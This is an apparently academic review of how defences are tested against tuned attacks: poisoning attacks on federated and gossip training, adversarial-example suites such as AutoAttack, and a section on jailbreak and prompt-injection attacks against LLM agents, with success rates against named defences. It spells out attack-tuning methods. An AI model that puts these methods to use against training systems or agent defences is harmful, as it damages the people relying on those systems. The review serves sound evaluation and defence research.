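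The starting value limits which magnitudes the search can reach. In the published pseudocode the first move is a quarter of the starting value, and all the moves together add up to half of it. A search that starts at 6 can therefore never get below 3, and here it would find nothing. The method also works best if Krum accepts every $\gamma$ up to some limit, which is not quite true even in this small example. Between 1.5 and 2, the four malicious values are so close to the honest −0.5 that Krum outputs the honest value. A grid avoids both problems, but it can only find magnitudes on its list.

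The direction also mattered a great deal. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three: the opposite of the honest average, the opposite of its signs, and the negative standard deviations that ALIE uses. On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, these lowered accuracy by 14.2, 16.3 and 36.8 points. On MNIST with Krum, the opposite of the average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while the opposite of the signs lowered it by 24.1. To choose a direction, the attacker trains a small replica of the system, for instance with 20 honest and 4 malicious workers, and adopts whichever direction does the most harm there. The directions ranked the same in the full system. The attacker therefore chooses the direction only once, by its effect on accuracy, whereas the coefficient is chosen every round by other means.

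### When the attacker does not know the rule

An attacker who does not know $F$ cannot run the inner step of the recipe. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replace it with a guess about robust rules in general, namely that they distrust vectors far from the rest. Their *Min-Max* attack takes the largest $\gamma$ at which the malicious vector $b$ is no further from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other:

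$$\max_i \lVert b - g_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

*Min-Sum* limits the sum of the squared distances in a similar way. Neither condition contains $F$, so the magnitude depends on the honest vectors and the chosen direction but is the same for every learner. In the worked example, Min-Max stops at $\gamma = 1.5$, where the malicious value equals the lowest honest one, and Krum's error is 1.5 when it could have been 2.77.

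One would expect an attack that uses the rule to do better, and it usually did, though with exceptions that are worth a look. The introduction to *Manipulating the Byzantine* reports that on CIFAR-10, with an image network called AlexNet, accuracy fell by 11.8 points under Fang and colleagues' attack, 30.0 under ALIE and 45.6 under the tailored attack. These figures are for Bulyan, a rule that selects vectors much as Multi-Krum does and then takes their trimmed mean. They also mix two kinds of attacker. The 45.6 belongs to one who sees the honest workers' vectors, the other two figures to one who does not. Like for like, the falls in accuracy were:

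| What the attacker sees | Fang and colleagues | ALIE | Tailored | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest vectors | 12.3 | 33.8 | 45.6 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Only its own workers' data | 11.8 | 30.0 | 34.6 | 40.6 | 41.1 |

There were 50 workers, 10 of them malicious, and each figure is an average of three runs. The tailored attack beats the older ones in both rows, but its lead over ALIE shrinks from 11.8 points to 4.6 when the attacker cannot see the honest vectors. In that row, both attacks that do not use the rule beat the tailored attack.

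The case for tuning looks stronger elsewhere in the same results. On a data set of customers' purchases, with Krum as the aggregation rule, ALIE with its formula for $z$ raised accuracy by 15.8 points, probably because its small disturbances act as a mild regulariser. The tailored attack lowered accuracy by 61.3 points, to about chance. Anyone who tested Krum on this data set with ALIE alone would have missed that weakness.

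An attacker that does not know the learner can also learn from the results of its own attack. Telikani and Gandomi (2026) apply this idea outside distributed training in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*. A contextual bandit is a learner that repeatedly sees descriptions of several options, such as articles to recommend, chooses one, and finds out the reward only for that one. Their attack, AdvBandit, slightly alters the descriptions. The attacker sees the descriptions and choices but not the rewards, so it trains a model to imitate the learner and uses that model to work out the alterations.

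Three weights between 0 and 1 shape each alteration. They govern how hard it pushes the learner towards a bad option, how closely it keeps to normal statistics, and how smoothly it follows on from the previous alteration. Choosing the weights is a bandit problem in its own right, because the attacker has to balance settings that have worked against settings it has hardly tried. In each attacked round it takes the weights $\lambda$ that maximise

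$$\mu(\lambda) + \beta\,\sigma(\lambda)$$

where $\mu$ is the success it predicts from past attacks, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and $\beta$ sets how adventurous it is.

The weights differed between learners. On data from the review site Yelp, they were 0.92, 0.86 and 0.75 against NeuralUCB, a standard learner, and 0.85, 0.93 and 0.92 against R-NeuralUCB, which has protection against corrupted data. The attack succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time against NeuralUCB and 53.4 per cent against R-NeuralUCB. AdvBandit tunes its free parameters but not the size of its alterations, which is limited by the same fixed cap for every learner.

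### A new magnitude in every round

González and colleagues built the grid version of the recipe into ByzFL. The library includes both the ordinary forms of inner product manipulation and ALIE and adaptive versions, Opt-IPM and Opt-ALIE. For each new set of honest vectors, the adaptive versions try a preset range of $\tau$ and keep the value that maximizes the distance between the honest mean and the aggregate. *Fixing by Mixing* had already used the same search and describes it as greedy, meaning that it picks the best option for the current round and ignores later rounds.

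The alternative is to hold one magnitude for an entire run, repeat the run for each candidate, and keep the lowest accuracy. Li and colleagues did this on a small scale with their two values of $\varepsilon$. This kind of search can compare magnitudes by the final accuracy that the paper reports. A search inside the run needs a proxy that is available immediately, usually distance from the honest average, because the model's accuracy in round 800 is still unknown in round 50.

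A greedy search for the magnitude may produce a weaker attack than a constant does, even though an attacker who is free to change the magnitude could in principle always leave it alone. *Fixing by Mixing* appears to contain an example. Its sign-flipping attack sends the negative of the honest average, which is inner product manipulation with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 1. The paper also tests inner product manipulation with a magnitude tuned in every round. On MNIST, with 4 Byzantine workers among 17 and very uneven data, the trimmed mean reached 70.0 per cent accuracy under the tuned attack and only 27.5 per cent under the fixed one.

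The five runs behind each figure varied a lot, with standard deviations of 17 and 9 points, but the gap between the two figures is more than 40 points. The search range may have left out $\varepsilon = 1$. If it included that value, the magnitudes that caused the largest distance in each round were not the ones that did the most harm over 800 rounds. Tuning worked as intended against Krum, where accuracy was 10.3 per cent under the tuned attack and 51.2 per cent under the fixed one.

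*Manipulating the Byzantine* reports a milder case. On a dataset of handwritten characters, with the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule, an attacker who knew everything and maximised the distance lowered the model's accuracy by 24.3 points. The Min-Max attack, which does not use the aggregation rule, lowered it by 29.7 points.

Distance is an imperfect proxy partly because, as *Fall of Empires* pointed out, it ignores direction. Outputs of 2.2 and −0.2 are equally far from an honest average of 1, but only the second reverses the step. Fixing $p$ in advance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a rule that treats each coordinate separately can change the direction of the push.

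The search grows when there is no server. In a *gossip* network each node holds its own copy of the model and repeatedly adjusts it towards the copies of its neighbours. A Byzantine node can then tell each neighbour something different. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, make use of this. Against honest node $i$, whose parameters are $x_i$, the Byzantine neighbours send $x_i + \zeta_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the direction of the attack. A separate line search for every honest node picks the $\zeta_i$ that maximises

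$$\Bigl\lVert F\bigl((w_{ij},\, x_i - x_j)_{j \in n(i)}\bigr) - \sum_{j \in n_H(i)} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j) \Bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $n(i)$ is the set of the node's neighbours, $n_H(i)$ is the set of honest ones among them, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$. The formula is the usual distance between the rule's output and what the honest neighbours alone would have produced. The attack starts from $x_i$ because the average over the whole network may be far from the node's neighbourhood, and a vector built around that average would stand out.

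Gaucher and colleagues search for the attack magnitude because a rule that trims outliers discards a poorly tuned attack, and training then continues as if there were no attack.

### Harm that builds up over rounds

A greedy search does not account for pushes from different rounds cancelling, so Schroth and colleagues kept successive pushes aligned. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how serious the cancelling is. (The first author is a different Xie from the one who wrote *Fall of Empires*.) They trained a model on MNIST with the trimmed mean, added one fake worker for every five genuine ones, and counted the coordinates in which the malicious vector changed sign from one round to the next.

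Under Fang and colleagues' attack, about 10 per cent of the signs flipped in each of roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The share that flipped then rose and stayed above 40 per cent for about the last 1,500 rounds, and by the end the model was accurate again.

A hundred pushes of length 1 in independent random directions typically move the model a distance of about 10, the square root of 100. If a defence weakens each push to length 0.3 but all hundred go in the same direction, they move the model a distance of 30.

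The attack that Xie, Fang and Gong propose, PoisonedFL, is built on this. At the start the attacker draws a random sign, plus or minus, for every parameter of the model, and keeps this list of signs $s$ to the end. If $g^t$ is the aggregated update in round $t$, the aim is

$$\max \; \Bigl\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} g^t \Bigr\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^t\Bigr) = s$$

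A model that moves far enough in a random direction ends up with predictions no better than chance. The attacker cannot maximise the total movement directly, because the later updates do not exist yet, so in each round it maximises $\lVert g^t \rVert$ while requiring $g^t$ to have the signs $s$. The search still runs one round at a time, but its gains now add up across rounds.

The attacker in PoisonedFL knows neither the rule nor any honest vector, so it sets the magnitude by observing the model that the server sends out. The malicious update is $c$ times as long as the model's last change, with $c$ starting at 8. The attacker then counts the parameters whose movement over the past 50 rounds agrees with $s$. If the server were filtering out the malicious updates, about half the parameters would agree by chance. If the count is not significantly above half at the 1 per cent level, the attacker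 multiplies $c$ by 0.7, but never lowers it below 0.5.

On MNIST with the trimmed mean, the model misclassified 2.1 per cent of test images without an attack, 6.8 per cent under Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack and 88.7 per cent under PoisonedFL. The tailored attack had access to the aggregation rule and to every genuine worker's update. An experimenter who relied on it would have reported an accuracy loss of less than five percentage points.

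Across five data sets and eight defences, PoisonedFL did more harm than each of the seven older attacks in 32 of 40 cases. In six others, it and at least one older attack reduced the model to guessing or worse. In the remaining two, an older attack did more harm. One of these was again the trimmed mean, on the purchase data, where Fang and colleagues' attack caused an error of 70.0 per cent and PoisonedFL 53.9 per cent. PoisonedFL differs from the older attacks in direction as well as time horizon, so the comparison does not isolate how much harm an attacker gives up by choosing magnitudes greedily. It does make a small loss under a per-round search much less reassuring.

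Gaucher and colleagues reach a similar view of gossip networks. They call an existing attack, Dissensus, short-sighted because it tries to maximise the disagreement among honest nodes after only the next exchange. Their own attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, targets the disagreement that would take longest to die out over many exchanges. This is roughly a split between the two parts of the network with the weakest links between them, and the attack pushes those parts away from each other. In a single series of runs on MNIST, it did more damage than Dissensus or ALIE to three of the four algorithms they tested. The attack's direction takes later exchanges into account, but its magnitudes still come from the line search on the current round.

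### The best checkpoint

A search over attacks ends with a number for each learner, and ByzFL's is what González and colleagues call worst-case maximal accuracy. For a given number of Byzantine workers and a given unevenness of the data, the library runs every attack on the user's list. For each attack it records the highest test accuracy that the model reached at any point in training, and it reports the lowest of these:

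$$W(L) = \min_{a} \; \max_{t} \; \mathrm{acc}_t(L,a)$$

González and colleagues argue that the minimum makes comparisons fairer, since a rule may do well only against the attacks its designers had in mind. For example, a trimmed mean with some preprocessing does well against Opt-ALIE but badly against two other attacks. The minimum also compensates for some failures of the search. In *Fixing by Mixing*, which reports the same kind of number, the trimmed mean's minimum is 27.5 per cent because of the fixed sign-flipping attack, regardless of how poorly the tuned version did.

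The maximum over $t$ favours the learner, because an attacker can lower $W$ only by keeping the model bad throughout training. $W$ can never be lower than the worst final accuracy, and it can be much higher. Suppose one learner reaches 80 per cent and then falls to 10, while another reaches 75 and stays there. The first learner ranks higher by best checkpoint, even though its final model is far worse. This particularly affects inner product manipulation, because that attack gets stronger as the true gradient shrinks. If the attack starts only after some progress, as it did in *Fall of Empires*, the best checkpoint may even date from before the attack.

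Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the operator has clean, labelled data. An operator who does can save the model at intervals and deploy the best version. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assume this when they define the result of training as the model with the highest accuracy on validation data. An operator without such data cannot tell which checkpoint is best, so $W$ describes a model that the operator could not have known to choose. Using the same test images to select the checkpoint and score it also introduces a small upward bias.

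### What a grid costs

*Fixing by Mixing* uses five attacks and five random seeds, so testing four aggregation rules in one setting takes $4 \times 5 \times 5 = 100$ training runs. Two of the attacks, ALIE and inner product manipulation, have a magnitude to tune. With ten candidates for each, and every candidate held constant through a run, the count becomes

$$4 \times 5 \times (2 \times 10 + 3) = 460$$

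On MNIST the paper covers three numbers of Byzantine workers and three degrees of unevenness in the data, which makes nine settings. At 100 runs per setting the total is 900, and at 460 it is 4,140. A researcher could use fewer runs by searching the grid with one seed and repeating only the worst magnitude with all five seeds, which takes $4 \times (2 \times 10 + 5 \times 5) = 180$ runs per setting. However, the choice of worst magnitude would then depend on a single noisy run.

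A grid search inside each round needs no extra training runs. Trying ten candidates per round for 800 rounds takes 8,000 trial aggregations, but the honest workers compute their gradients only once per round, and that step usually takes the most computation. In a gossip network, the number of trials also grows with the number of honest nodes. Gaucher and colleagues had 26 in one experiment. AdvBandit searches throughout the attack. With 200 attacks in 5,000 rounds, it took 132 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as the attacks that Telikani and Gandomi compared it with.

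An attack magnitude that can change every round allows too many schedules to search exhaustively. Ten candidate magnitudes in each of 800 rounds give $10^{800}$ schedules, and measuring the true damage of any one of them requires training a model to the end.

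## The case for attacking every defence in the same way

The strength of a tuned attack depends on the search used to tune it, which the testers have to design. If one team tries three magnitudes against its defence and another team tries thirty, the second defence will tend to look weaker even if it is no worse. A *fixed suite*, which is a set of attacks with preset rules that everyone runs unchanged against every defence, removes this difference in searching.

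Inventors usually test their own defences, and they want them to survive. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, complained that so many published defences had later failed that nobody could judge a new one without an independent test. They wanted a protocol that does not depend on who runs it and needs no manual adjustment for each defence.

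Designing an attack for each defence is also slow, and the defence's code often does not run. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) identified 211 papers that proposed defences against adversarial examples and had public code. They got the code working for 46, and most of the rest still failed after a few hours of effort. Published results are hard to compare as well. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reruns earlier methods on the same models and tasks wherever it can, because the original papers had used different ones.

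### How AutoAttack tunes itself

Croce and Hein's suite, AutoAttack, tests image classifiers against adversarial examples. The budget is the largest change $\varepsilon$ to any pixel, often 8/255 of the full range. Within that limit the usual attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, alters the image in many small steps:

$$x_{k+1} = P\bigl(x_k + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\bigr)$$

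Here $L$ is the *damage objective*, the quantity that the attacker's search maximises to try to cause a mistake, and $P$ brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back within that limit. The step size $\eta$ is a free parameter. The attack overshoots good solutions if the steps are too long, and stalls before reaching them if the steps are too short.

AutoAttack's version of PGD starts with a step size of $\eta = 2\varepsilon$ and can halve it at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised $L$, or if the step size was not halved at that checkpoint and the best value of $L$ has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. Just after step 70, the step size may therefore still be $2\varepsilon$ for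 one classifier but $\varepsilon/8$ for another.

Croce and Hein compared this rule with six ordinary versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 classifiers. The automatic version did more damage than the best of the six on 32, 37 and 35 classifiers under the three damage objectives they tried. It did less damage mainly against defences that obscure the gradient, where the largest fixed step size worked best.

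The objective needs as much care as the step size. The usual choice, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Suppose it gives scores of 9, 6 and 3 to three classes, and the first is correct. The probability of the correct class is then 95 per cent. If we multiply all the scores by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions, but the probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient becomes zero and the attack has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative is a ratio of score differences:

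$$L = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. One classifier in their tests kept 89.5 per cent accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 0 per cent when it used a variant of this ratio.

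AutoAttack runs PGD with both objectives and adds two older attacks. One, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The other, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs no gradient. An image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all four attacks. If $c_i(a)$ is 1 when the classifier still gets image $i$ right under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, then the reported accuracy is

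$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a c_i(a) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(a)$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy under the single most damaging attack. For one classifier it was 29.1 per cent, while the left-hand side was 26.9 per cent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already recommended choosing the best attack for each image in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). This is not possible for attacks on training, because every test image goes to the same trained model, so the minimum has to be taken over whole training runs.

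AutoAttack is therefore parameter-free only in the sense that its user doesn't have to tune anything. It uses the same $\varepsilon$ and the same rule for choosing the step size on every classifier, but the resulting step size can differ. When ByzFL's suite includes Opt-IPM and Opt-ALIE, it likewise fixes the rule for choosing attack magnitudes and lets the magnitudes vary. Anyone who accepts a fixed suite of this kind already accepts most of the argument for tuning, though the suite does prevent testers from inventing a new attack for each defence.

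Tuning an attack by a preset rule can make it as effective as AutoAttack, but it does not make up for a poor objective. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, tuned a fast minimum-norm attack separately to each of nine robust classifiers, using 100 images. The best configuration reduced average accuracy to 64 per cent, matching AutoAttack's result on the same classifiers. With cross-entropy as the objective, average accuracy never fell below 83 per cent, whatever the other settings.

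Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers from published defences. In 48 cases, accuracy was lower than the defence's developers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. In the remaining case, it was 0.03 points higher, and the developers had used an attack that required far more computation.

The ranking also changed, so the accuracies reported in the papers were a poor guide to choosing a defence. Among 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255, the two with the highest reported accuracy fell from 68.7 and 66.9 per cent to 36.5 and 26.9, and came 17th and 22nd. The classifier with the third-highest reported accuracy fell from 62.5 to 59.5 per cent and came first.

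### A leaderboard open to stronger attacks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The organisers test every classifier in a category themselves, under the same budget, instead of relying on the inventors' figures. Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed classifier can submit the result, even if the attack works only on that classifier. The leaderboard then shows the lowest accuracy found so far next to AutoAttack's figure. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on such submissions and received too few.

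The software also warns users when AutoAttack may have overestimated a classifier's robustness. One sign is that an attack without access to the gradient lowers accuracy more than the attacks that use it, even though the gradient should help. This happened with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that deliberately makes the gradient useless. Its inventors had reported 52.4 per cent accuracy, and AutoAttack found 18.5. The organisers reduced it to 7.4 by starting Square Attack 30 times instead of once.

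RobustBench achieves this reliability partly by excluding classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, that make random choices, or that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Standard attacks often fail on such classifiers even when the classifiers are not robust. Croce and colleagues admit that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and plan to lift them if reliable standard tests appear. Until then, comparing one of these defences with the rest requires an attack designed for it.

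### When the attacker knows the defence

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence. Hardly any papers on new defences included such a test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been published with an adaptive test. Using existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the published claims.

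Both sides can cite this result. The inventors knew their defences better than anyone and still missed attacks built from familiar parts, which is a good reason to want a test they do not control. But no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, so a suite of attacks chosen in advance could have failed to break some of them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

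Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated much of the work of designing adaptive attacks. They split known attacks into reusable parts, such as attack algorithms, objectives and ways of replacing a component that blocks the gradient. Their program first looks for a version of the classifier that is easier to attack. It then searches for the attack that fools the classifier on the most images, removes those images, and searches for another attack on the rest. To save time, it tries many candidates on a few images and keeps only the best quarter for larger tests.

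On 10 of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong and typically twice as fast. The rule is still fixed, since the same program runs on every defence, but the program chooses from many more attacks. Yao and colleagues left people to invent new parts, but AI agents now do some of that work. *Claudini* reports that agents with a fixed computing budget discovered algorithms for attacking language models that were stronger than the existing ones.

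A small suite of attacks misses more weaknesses in some models than in others. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, assembled 576 attacks from interchangeable parts and tried them on seven data sets. The best attack depended heavily on the data, the threat model and whether the model had been trained to resist attacks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) found that 17 attacks together lowered the accuracy of top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences by less than one percentage point more than a single strong attack did. Those defences probably had fewer unusual weaknesses left to find, because leaderboards admit only certain kinds of classifier and the top-ranked ones have already survived a strong suite. Relying on a small suite is much riskier for a defence that works in a new way.

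### Stored attacks on language models

Language-model defences mostly deal with two threats. In a *jailbreak*, users try to make a model do something its maker forbids. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in text, such as an email or web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Many tests replay a stored collection of attack texts. Unlike AutoAttack, these tests have no rule that responds to the defence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agents still use a fixed attack strategy.

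Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, however much computation that took. Their automated search could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario, but when it succeeded, the median number of attempts it needed was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

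Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools to do office and travel tasks while exposed to text planted to misdirect it. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two models with no defence and with three of the defences. Spotlighting marks off trusted from untrusted text, PIGuard is a filter for injections, and MELON compares the agent's behaviour in two runs.

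| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have scored a perfect zero on that model. The search shows that Spotlighting and PIGuard gave the model some protection and that MELON gave it little. On Gemini, the stored attack did not reveal PIGuard's lead over MELON. That lead came with a loss of usefulness, since the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74 per cent without it.

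Nasr and colleagues warn against using their 12 results to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed and they chose the attack for each defence separately. The rows of the table are easier to compare because they share a benchmark, a search program and a limit on attempts. This part of the study therefore resembles a fixed suite that adapts by rule. Knowledge of the defence still helped. Against MELON on another model, Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without that knowledge and 95 per cent with it.

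The competition also shows that a defence can look considerably stronger or weaker depending on the tester. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program tried, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AutoDojo* that Nasr and colleagues often involved a person in creating the attacks, so others cannot reproduce the test or run it on a large scale. They instead apply one procedure to every defence. For each target, a language model writes a new attack text six times, and the only feedback it receives is how often each earlier text succeeded. They tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, replacing the stored attack with this procedure raised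 the success rate from 0 to 28.0 per cent against the filter PIGuard and from 7.2 to 15.4 per cent against the filter ProtectAI.

Nasr and colleagues had reached success rates of 71 per cent against PIGuard and 90 per cent against ProtectAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and tasks were different, so the gap has more than one cause, but a procedure limited to six new texts probably misses attacks that a longer search would find. Some defences resisted attacks well in *AutoDojo*, especially those that restrict what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. CaMeL, the most effective, also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

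Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. For the defences in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average attack success rate on one model was 21.7 per cent under the best stored attack and 41.8 per cent under the best adaptive one. On a second model the gap was 11.5 points. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, run the same AI attackers against every defender and let them react to earlier responses. If only the first attempt counts, the attackers succeed 0 to 1 per cent of the time. The attacker stays constant while the attack varies, which is also how advocates of tuning describe a fair test.

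### Suites as a minimum test

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum that any new defence should face, not as the ultimate attack. This answers much of the criticism, because failing the suite is much stronger evidence against a defence than passing it is for one.

When a defence fails under attack, the result is conclusive whether the attack was general or made for that defence, because anyone can check that the altered image stays within the budget and that the classifier mislabels it. But the failure refutes only the claim about that particular model. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a broken defence may still contain a useful idea.

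Passing does not show how far a defence's true accuracy under attack lies below its measured accuracy. Occasionally a defence has a *certificate*, a proved limit on the damage any attack within the threat model can do. One MNIST classifier in Croce and Hein's tests scored 93.96 per cent under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of at least 93.32 per cent, so no attack within the budget could have lowered the result by more than 0.64 points. Without a certificate, the gap could be small or, as with k-Winners-Take-All, more than half the measured accuracy. Knowing that two defences both pass is therefore not enough to tell which is better.

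A pass also holds only for the attack budget used in the test. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examined six defences meant to stop people from retraining a language model for harmful purposes. When the attack ran for longer, harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs.

Passing the suite is weaker evidence of robustness once the suite is public, because designers can adjust a defence until it passes. This is partly why RobustBench invites adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues give the same warning about automated attacks, including their own, and say that designers should not treat passing them as the goal.

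Passing an adaptive test is better evidence, but it still matters who ran the test. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests its own defence against prompt injection with a procedure adapted from Nasr and colleagues. Only 4 of 61 attacks succeeded on one model and 6 of 61 on another, while several older defences did much worse, and a larger search budget made no difference. This is a far stronger result than blocking every attack from a set of stored texts. However, most of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed adaptive tests run by their inventors. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the field still needs a standard adaptive test, run by independent testers who know how each defence works.

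## The case for equal attacker resources and realistic limits

A tuned attack shows how a learner does against the worst attack the threat model allows. If the threat model allows more than any real attacker could manage, the result may be a poor guide to which learner an operator should use. Suppose one aggregation rule does best when a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, and another does best when one worker in ten thousand is. A test with a quarter of the workers Byzantine favours the first rule, even if nobody could take over that many machines.

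Researchers who want equal resources fix the number of corrupted participants, queries to the model, hours of computing or attempts, and allow the attacker the same amount against every learner. Since nobody knows a real attacker's resources exactly, they report results at several levels. The set $\mathcal{A}$ in the worst-case formula then shrinks to the attacks that these resources allow, but the attacker may still choose the magnitude that hurts each learner most. Their disagreement with worst-case testing is about how large this set should be.

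Some resource limits apply to real attackers, while others come from the tester. The number of phones a criminal could take over limits the harm they can do. The number of steps in an attack program, however, usually reflects how long the tester was willing to wait, and a real attacker could run the program for longer.

### Robustness curves

A *robustness curve* plots performance against the attacker's budget. For adversarial examples, the budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to an image, and the curve gives the share of images that the classifier still gets right at each $\varepsilon$. A tester could run a separate attack for every $\varepsilon$, but a *minimum-norm attack* gives the whole curve from one search per image. It looks for the smallest change $v$ that causes a mistake:

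$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+v) \ne y$$

Here $f_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, and $y$ is the correct class. The norm $\lVert v \rVert_p$ measures the size of the change. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any pixel, with $p=2$ the ordinary Euclidean length, with $p=1$ the sum of all the changes, and with $p=0$ the number of values changed. If $d(x)$ is the smallest change that the search finds for image $x$, the curve is

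$$r(\varepsilon) = \text{share of images with } d(x) > \varepsilon$$

Suppose fooling classifier A on five images takes changes of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 units, and fooling classifier B on the same images takes 1, 2, 6, 9 and 12. At $\varepsilon=2$, A gets all five right and B gets three. At $\varepsilon=5$, A gets none right and B still gets three. A benchmark with a single $\varepsilon$ would rank one first without showing that the order depends on $\varepsilon$.

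The search varies the size of the change, so the tester doesn't have to choose one. One method keeps a limit on the change to each image, tightening it whenever the attack fools the classifier and loosening it whenever the attack fails. The search may miss a smaller change that would also have worked, so any error in the measured curve favours the classifier.

Byzantine workers can send vectors of any length, so a learner is no safer if the shortest harmful vector is long. Minimum-norm attacks therefore don't apply directly to this setting. The natural attacker budget to plot on the horizontal axis is the share of Byzantine workers, and the experimenter still has to search for the worst attack magnitude at each share.

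### Spending a fixed number of queries

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built a full evaluation around these curves in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks on 30 image classifiers and took the smallest change that any attack found for each image. For each classifier, these smallest changes give the *attack frontier*, the lowest curve that the pool can produce.

To score a single attack they use an index from an earlier benchmark, AttackBench. Let $S_a$ be the area under the curve that attack $a$ produces, $S_*$ the area under the frontier, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The attack's score is

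$$\frac{r(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - S_a}{r(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - S_*}$$

An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1. If an attack on classifier A above found a change of 4 instead of 3 on one image and matched the frontier on the others, it would score $(5-4)/(5-3.8)$, or 0.83.

Running every attack to its limit takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues combine some of them into ensembles with a fixed number of queries per image, where each forward or backward pass through the classifier counts as one query. Their algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step, it gives more queries to one attack run, up to 1,000 per run, choosing the increase that improves the average score most per added query. They built the ensembles on 17 classifiers, saved them at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and tested them on the other 13. The average scores on the two groups differed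 by less than 0.4 percentage points.

The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13 classifiers. The lead is the extra reduction in accuracy at the $\varepsilon$ that AutoAttack's users normally choose.

| Measure of change | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the usual $\varepsilon$ | Average lead at the usual $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
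| $p=1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| $p=2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
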